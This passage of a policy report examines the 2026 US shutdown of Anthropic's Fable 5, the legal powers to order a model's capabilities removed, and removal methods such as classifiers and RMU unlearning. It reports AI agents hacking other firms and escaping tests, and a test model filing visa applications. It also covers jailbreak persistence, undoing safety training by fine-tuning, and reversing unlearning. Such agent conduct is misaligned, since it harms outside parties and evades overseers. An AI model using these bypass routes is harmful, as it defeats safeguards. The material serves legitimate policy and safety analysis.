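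The two sides may also disagree less than it seems about what happened before the letter. Officials may have asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model without giving it anything in writing. Neither of the company's accounts mentions or denies such a request. The House members asked Commerce when it had first raised its concerns and whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and respond. A short written finding, sent to the company with the order, would have settled most of these questions.

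Without one, people looked for other motives. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a California judge struck down one version of the supply-chain label in August for violating the company's constitutional rights, while an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. Neither ruling concerned the export order, and officials hostile to Anthropic could still have been right about a security flaw. But the earlier dispute made it more important for Commerce to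 show its evidence.

### A better filter on the same weights

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is for one known technique and is little help in predicting how often a new one would succeed. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't give the number of attempts or how much the testers varied their prompts. Even a low failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If a technique works once in every 100 attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks, which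 should make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". When members of Congress asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he named CAISI. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this helps the company's case more than the government's, because the body responsible for assessing such risks thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had found inadequate. CAISI might still have considered one gap in them serious, but only its own report could show whether it did.

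The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin to let fewer dangerous ones through. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return, though their complaints don't establish that the classifier was the cause.

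Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. A user who repeated Amazon's requests might therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. This routing is reasonable if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 adds to existing tools, but the fix probably did little to stop anyone from finding or exploiting the flaws that prompted the order.

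The order ended with better suppression of hacking ability, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of that ability was removed from the weights. The government doesn't appear to have wanted it removed. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version better suited to hacking, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Removing the ability from the weights would have taken it from those defenders too.

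Export controls are a limited way to remove a capability because they let the government decide who may receive a technology, but not how a developer should change it. Commerce got a technical change only because Anthropic wanted its customers back.

### How the order ended

The June letter offered an "individually-validated license" as a formal way out. Such a licence suits a shipment of machine parts to a named buyer, but it is hard to see how it would work for a model that, by Anthropic's count, served hundreds of millions of people. The House members asked what criteria the department would use to lift the controls or grant a licence, how long that would take, and who in the administration would decide.

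In practice the two sides negotiated. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned "significant progress", and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane, which represented a company that sued over the shutdown, lists the three commitments that Lutnick recorded:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models
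- to tell the government about malicious activity

None of them includes a number or a test. Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that blocking one technique 99% of the time would help end the order, and it can't know whether 95% would have been enough. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

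Commerce would have had to choose a standard if it had stated a test. Fable 5 would still fail a standard that nobody could get past its safeguards, and so would every competing model if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If the standard was instead that Fable 5 must not give attackers more help than other available models, Anthropic could have argued from the first evening that Fable 5 already met it. Anthropic and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

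### Congress and the courts

Kessler defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, and said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. As Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models. Asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen."

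Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the president's executive order of 2 June. That order invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Kessler's answer makes participation sound much less voluntary. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, according to Spencer Fane, so officials may now be able to limit access to a model without a formal order.

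The executive order also gave officials 60 days to develop a way of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarking behind that decision is classified, so the public might not learn why the government had stopped a model, even if the standard were clear.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, reports a concern that the process for lifting the controls was opaque and would make the industry less stable and trustworthy. It also cites reports that the sudden loss of the models renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. Its suggestions for Congress include increasing oversight and passing new legislation, or waiting to see how the disputes with Anthropic turn out.

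Anthropic complied without challenging the export order in court, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and two other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026).

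The company dropped the lawsuit after Commerce lifted the controls (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the case produced no ruling on whether Commerce may treat remote use of a model as an export.

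## Legal powers that could support a removal order, and their limits

A regulator who wants a hazardous capability removed needs a legal power that addresses the danger and, unlike the export rules that stopped Fable 5, applies to the model itself. The table lists the main powers that might qualify, as of December 2026.

| Power | What triggers it | What it can order | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
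| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of certain duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk after an evaluation | Compliance, mitigation, restricted supply, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal output from a public service | Stopping and deleting the output; correcting the model, including by further training | The provider must act by itself; regulators enforce | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
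| US FTC Act, Section 5 (unfairness) | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | An end to the practice; in settlements, deletion of models | The FTC, or a federal court at its request | Usually none for a first breach; more than $50,000 for each breach of a final order |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | A substantial product hazard | A halt to sales, public warnings, repair, replacement or refund | The Consumer Product Safety Commission after a hearing; a court if the hazard is imminent | Up to $120,000 per violation, with a cap of about $17 million for a related series |
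| California's SB 53 | Failure to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report an incident | No express power over the model | A court, at the attorney general's request | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar failures | No express power over the model | A court, at the attorney general's request | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
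| White House directive of 9 October 2026 | A security incident involving a company's model | Reporting and remedying the incident | A White House task force | None stated |

Only the Chinese measures list further training as a remedy. Article 93 is the only power in the table that lets an authority take a general-purpose model off the market because of harm it might cause.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

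General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on such models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A provider therefore can't defeat an order by arguing that a different country's authority should have decided the case, as OpenAI did to defeat Italy's fine.

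As the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it

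The mitigation power is the best fit for a hazardous capability. If the AI Office tested a model and found that it could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus, it could request mitigation without showing that anyone had been harmed or that the developer had used unlawful data. But Article 93 doesn't define mitigation, so the provider could offer a classifier and leave the weights unchanged. If the Commission wanted the knowledge removed from the weights, it would have to explain why suppression wasn't enough. Its argument would be strong if the provider planned to release the weights, and weaker if the model ran only on the provider's servers.

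Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with its request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. It might still prefer the fine if removing the capability would ruin its best product, so the power to withdraw the model matters.

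Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, under a paragraph of Article 93 reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. The talks that ended the Fable 5 shutdown followed a similar path, but no statute governed them. A provider also gets the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Unless the danger is too urgent, that law requires an authority to state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond, whereas Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes.

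The power to demand compliance in Article 93 mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but it must evaluate the model before it can request a specific mitigation. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties.

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright.

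A harder case followed in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes it as the Act's first test over incidents at AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays Euronews' report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents, AI systems that act on their own, had hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this conduct. One difficulty is that its duties apply to models on the EU market, but a model can break out of a test before it is released. The Commission had apparently made no Article 93 request by early December, so nobody knows how much mitigation it would accept.

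### China's duty to correct a model

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and delete it. The provider must then correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. An April 2023 draft gave providers three months to prevent the model from generating such content again, but the final version dropped this deadline.

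The duty applies even if no regulator has investigated or issued an order, which makes it much quicker than Article 93. The provider can't satisfy it just by deleting one bad answer, because the duty extends to the model that produced the answer.

But this duty covers only a model's behaviour, so if a model could write a devastating cyberattack and nobody had yet asked it to, there would be no illegal output to correct. Further training usually suppresses an output without removing the underlying capability, and the measures don't require anyone to test whether the capability remains. They also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a laboratory used only internally.

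Illegal content in China is a very broad category that includes pornography and material that promotes terrorism, incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. A regulator can therefore use the same duty to have both bomb-making instructions and criticism of the government removed. A democracy that copied the mechanism would need a much narrower definition of illegal content.

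### American law on unfair practices and unsafe products

The FTC could try to treat releasing a model with poor safeguards as an unfair practice. Since 1994, the FTC Act has required the agency to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

A bank customer whose savings are stolen in an AI-assisted hack could hardly have avoided the loss, but the model's developer would argue that a criminal caused it. A federal appeals court rejected a similar defence in 2015, in a case against the hotel chain Wyndham, whose weak security had let hackers steal guests' payment details. The court held that a company can be responsible for a foreseeable injury even when someone else commits the crime. However, Wyndham had failed to protect its own customers' data, whereas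 a model developer would be answering for attacks on people who aren't its customers.

The FTC would also have to show that the harm outweighs the benefits, which is harder because software defenders use the same hacking skills. A narrow remedy, such as blocking exploit code for unvetted users, would be easier to defend than removing the skill. The FTC's decision to abandon its order against Rytr also suggests that its current leadership has little interest in bringing such a case.

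Under recall law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to repair a product, replace it or refund the price if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. But the statute defines a consumer product as an "article", which probably does not cover a chatbot running on a distant server. The law is also mainly concerned with physical injury, so it would be hard to apply to a model that helps thieves empty bank accounts.

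The best example of a recall that changed AI software is Tesla's in December 2023. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. It sent the cars a software update that added warnings and checks, so nobody had to return a vehicle. Four months later the road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. A recall of an AI model could follow the same sequence, but Congress would first need to give an agency clear authority over models.

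### The California and New York frontier laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. Developers' duties include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). According to a California Assembly legislative analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must normally report an incident within 15 days. The bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek a civil penalty.

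Under SB 53, a developer could publish a framework that tolerates a dangerous capability, follow it and break no rule. The law would give the attorney general useful evidence about the capability but no express power to have it removed. The attorney general would have a case if the developer promised a safeguard in the framework and never built it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it.

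California had considered a similar ban in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to another California Assembly analysis, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The bill would have given the state grounds to act against a capability even if the developer had met every publication requirement.

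### The White House directive of 9 October 2026

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that President Trump then put the director of national intelligence and the chair of the FTC in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

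The task force issued its first directive five days later. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any agency system. Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped.

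The directive requires AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and calls this a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes it as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. When the force started work a week later, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

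The duty to remedy may matter more than the duty to report. Anthropic could have remedied the visa incident by cutting the test model's internet connection, by training it not to fill in official forms, or by abandoning it. These measures leave very different amounts of capability in place, and the directive apparently doesn't specify which is required. A company that refused to act could ask which statute required it to. The FTC's involvement may eventually provide a legal basis, but the FTC would still have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice. For now, the directive is best understood as a warning from officials who have other ways to put pressure on a company, as Anthropic found in June.

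### Proposals for court orders and shutdowns

On 18 September, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Four outside experts advised on the work. The ideas under consideration include an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

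Anthropic answered with a letter on 15 October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's plan, in which independent evaluators would report serious risks to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could then ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed likely in the near term. The order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. It could therefore apply to models that have not been put on the market, which Article 93 probably doesn't cover.

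Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but argued that a law that covered only shutdowns could create false comfort. It preferred to add narrower controls, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. These controls are sensible when a single agent or user misbehaves, but they don't change what the model can do. The company had an obvious interest in involving judges, because officials had taken its best product offline in June without showing their evidence to a court. It has circulated a draft federal bill that would give the Commerce Department a role similar to the one it proposed for California's attorney general.

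OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October. According to Stanciuc, who cites Politico, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but didn't endorse court orders to block risky models. The report gives no reason. A company could reasonably worry that judges lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, or that a mistaken pause would let competitors overtake it. But if only the developer can decide to shut down a model, the public has to trust it to cut off its own main source of revenue.

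Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes three main changes:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
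- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

The governor's office justified the plan by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. It argued that the federal government was leaving companies to police themselves. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

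An emergency shutdown would be faster than Anthropic's court procedure, but the state would need to define an emergency and decide who can review the order afterwards. It is also a crude way to remove a capability, because it removes the whole model. If a model helped one customer write malware and a thousand others repair their software, all of them would lose it. The baseline standards might be more useful. If California limited how much a model may help an untrained person make a weapon, a developer would have to meet that limit to keep the model on sale, but could choose how.

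### The bills in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, proposes national rules for frontier models on the grounds that AI development affects the national economy and international competition enough to need uniform federal oversight. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors twice a year. The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks and recommend corrective action where necessary.

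The developer would have to tell the government how it was responding, and the auditor would give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. But the developer would only have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any". An auditor who found that a breach posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the attorney general within seven days. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day and an injunction to enforce the Act's duties. But those duties don't expressly include removing a capability that an auditor considers too dangerous, so a court would need to interpret the Act broadly to order anything done to the weights.

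Some of the draft's definitions would suit a removal order well. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological or chemical weapons only if that help isn't publicly available, so it covers only the capability a model adds. The draft also classifies the failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 could therefore trigger a report and an extra audit, with no need for export controls.

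According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced the same month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that surpasses people, as well as systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. A list of forbidden traits is the most direct legal basis for a removal order, because a regulator would only have to show that a model had one of them, not that the model had hurt anyone or that its developer had broken a promise. But the list is hard to write. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. If so, companies would have to remove abilities from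 many ordinary products, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

### Free speech

A company could challenge a removal order under the First Amendment, which restricts the American government's power over speech. Courts have accepted since around 2000 that computer code can be speech. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine's publisher from posting a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, and so needed a less demanding justification.

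An order against writing working attack code would fit that reasoning fairly well, but an order against explaining how viruses spread would not. The second order would suppress textbook information, and courts are very suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject. An order is likely to be safer from legal challenge the more closely it describes a function.

Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. Users have their own claim, since the First Amendment protects the right to receive information. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nude images may clarify some of this, although a state can justify banning such images much more easily than banning scientific information.

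### Due process and compensation

The Constitution also bars the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. This right applies even when national security is at stake. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up its American wind farms, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer facing a removal order could rely on this case, particularly if officials gave it evidence only verbally, as Anthropic says they did in June.

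In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later if the food had been sound. This supports suspending a model immediately but gives less support for deleting it permanently, because a company can switch a wrongly suspended model back on but may have to spend months and a lot of money rebuilding a deleted one. A regulator could avoid this problem by having the company keep a sealed copy until the appeals are over, but the copy would have to be guarded.

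The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, so its developer would argue that a removal order requires compensation. Courts have traditionally let governments ban dangerous products without paying for them. In 2018 the federal government told owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, to destroy them or hand them in, and an appeals court refused to order compensation. But the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 because the agency that issued it had exceeded its powers under the statute. Courts could strike down a removal order for the same reason if an agency stretches an old law to cover AI models.

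An order to remove one capability is easier to defend against a compensation claim than an order to destroy the model, because the company keeps most of what it built. The order would be harder to defend if the removal damaged the model's other abilities so badly that customers left.

### Federal override and the refusal of licensing

Congress can override state law, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would bar states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, so California could probably still order a company to withdraw a model or block certain answers. Its power to order retraining is less clear. The state would argue that it was regulating a deployed product, while the company would answer that retraining is development because it produces a new model that the company hasn't yet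 deployed. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Newsom wants the federal government to adopt California's framework as a minimum that states can add to. Developers can fairly object to fifty separate regimes, because they usually deploy the same model weights everywhere. If California ordered a capability removed and Texas didn't, the developer would have to run two versions or give Texans the Californian one.

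The president has also ruled out mandatory licensing, the simplest legal basis for a removal order. Executive Order 14409, the order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary testing, created no licensing requirement. Under a licensing system like the one for medicines, a company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, and the regulator can suspend the licence if new evidence emerges. Without such a system, the government has to find a violation after release, usually with less information than the developer has. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic through export law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, their main products can be suspended with little notice. Congress could still create a licensing system, and a later president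 could revoke the order.

### The Pentagon's demand for weaker safeguards

The powers in this section could also be used to make a model less safe. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree.

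Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the day before the deadline that the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one was based on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on its being essential to it. The Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. The department chose the supply-chain label rather than invoking the Act, so it is untested whether the Act can make a company supply a product without its safeguards.

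The department argued that the law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. One can accept that principle and still worry about how the government applied it. Within four months, one department punished Anthropic for keeping its safeguards, and another shut down Anthropic's models because the safeguards were too weak.

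A removal order and an order to strip out safeguards can look legally similar, since both require a developer to change its model's behaviour for national security reasons. An official with a broad power to require "corrections" could order a company to remove a model's hacking skills or its refusal to help track protesters. Article 93 offers some protection, because the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has found a serious risk. Neither the October directive nor the Defense Production Act contains a comparable condition. A legislature that creates a removal power could limit it to measures that reduce a specified danger and require the government to prove that danger to a judge.

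## Methods for removing or blocking a capability, and how well they work

A regulator may have the power to order a model corrected, but the developer needs a method that works. The table lists the main options, from least to most drastic.

| Method | What stays in the weights | Main cost | Useful ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Everything | Building and running a second AI system | Harmless requests that look harmful |
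| Trained refusals | Nearly everything | A short round of fine-tuning | Harmless requests that the model now declines |
| Machine unlearning | Most of the knowledge, in a form that is harder to reach | A short round of fine-tuning, or much more for versions that last | Neighbouring subjects, such as basic virology |
| Retraining on filtered data | Whatever the model can learn from the remaining data | A whole new training run | Anything useful that the filter discarded |
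| Deletion | Nothing | The model | Everything |

### Classifiers

The lightest methods change the system around the model. A developer can add a hidden instruction to every conversation telling the model to avoid a subject, but Bogen and colleagues consider such instructions generally imprecise. A classifier gives the developer more control. It can check requests, answers and the model's internal signals. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) lists checking internal signals as an option for developers who keep their weights private.

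Developers can build a classifier quickly, as Anthropic did during the shutdown of Fable 5. But a strict classifier also blocks legitimate work, and determined attackers can still get past it, as Shilov and colleagues point out.

Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting data could make it harder to build a filter. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so its developer probably has to train it on pictures of him. Similarly, an order to destroy every document about a dangerous virus could leave the company without the material it needs to build a filter for questions about that virus.

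### Trained refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes little computing power and works well enough against ordinary users, but people who can train the model further can undo it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, for under $200 in computing costs.

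Keeping the weights private doesn't fully solve this problem, because many companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, weakened its refusals. The models in both experiments date from 2023, and a company can screen the data customers submit. Even so, an order that relies on refusals should also cover any fine-tuning service the company sells.

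### How RMU works

Machine unlearning is meant to damage the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Researchers often compare new unlearning methods with RMU.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a layer produces a long list of numbers called activations and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at one fairly early layer whenever the text is hazardous, so that the later layers have nothing sensible to work with. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants:

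- **Total loss** = forget loss + α × retain loss
- **Forget loss** = the average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous texts
- **Retain loss** = the average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of harmless texts

M(t) is the activations of the model in training, and M₀(t) is those of the original model, which stays frozen. The vector u is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets how large the useless activations should be, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The forget loss is therefore small when hazardous text always produces the same large, meaningless signal. The retain loss is small when harmless text produces the same activations as in the original model. The number α sets the weight given to preserving the harmless activations. For Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues set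 c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

An earlier version pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. The researchers switched to a random direction after finding that the method's effect came from the size of the activations and that their direction hardly mattered.

RMU takes little computation. Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 training steps and changed the weights in only three layers. Their hazardous texts were biology papers and documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and their harmless texts were general Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless biology and security texts, but found that RMU worked better without them, because training on text too close to the hazardous material could restore the knowledge they were trying to remove.

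### What RMU achieved in 2024

To score the method, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the released set as 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that comes just before, is close to or forms one component of knowing how to build a weapon, but they don't ask how to build one, so that publishing the test doesn't help an attacker.

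The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

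Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while scores on general knowledge fell by at most two points. Zephyr's score fell similarly on 122 biology questions that the researchers considered too sensitive to publish, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones.

Scores in some related subjects fell more than the MMLU average did. Mixtral's score fell from 50% to 34% in virology and from 80% to 58% in computer security, although it barely changed in college biology. When the researchers used RMU to remove legal knowledge from Zephyr, its jurisprudence score fell from 71% to 37%, although they had wanted to preserve it. A developer that used RMU to comply with an order on viruses could therefore make its model much less useful to medical students.

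Li and colleagues didn't try to make the model unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage. They suggested giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, to avoid harming defenders. Anthropic later built a similar arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using classifiers.

Unlearning with RMU withstood jailbreaking in a small test, but fine-tuning reversed it. The jailbreaking test used one question from each field. An automated search for jailbreaks got an answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. When the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. They concluded that RMU does not protect a model whose weights are public.

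### How unlearned knowledge comes back

A model that answers correctly after more training on hazardous texts may have recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. For example, the retraining might include the year the World Health Organization was founded, and the test might ask for the year of an unrelated treaty. The first date gives no clue to the second, so if the model gets the treaty right, the date must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

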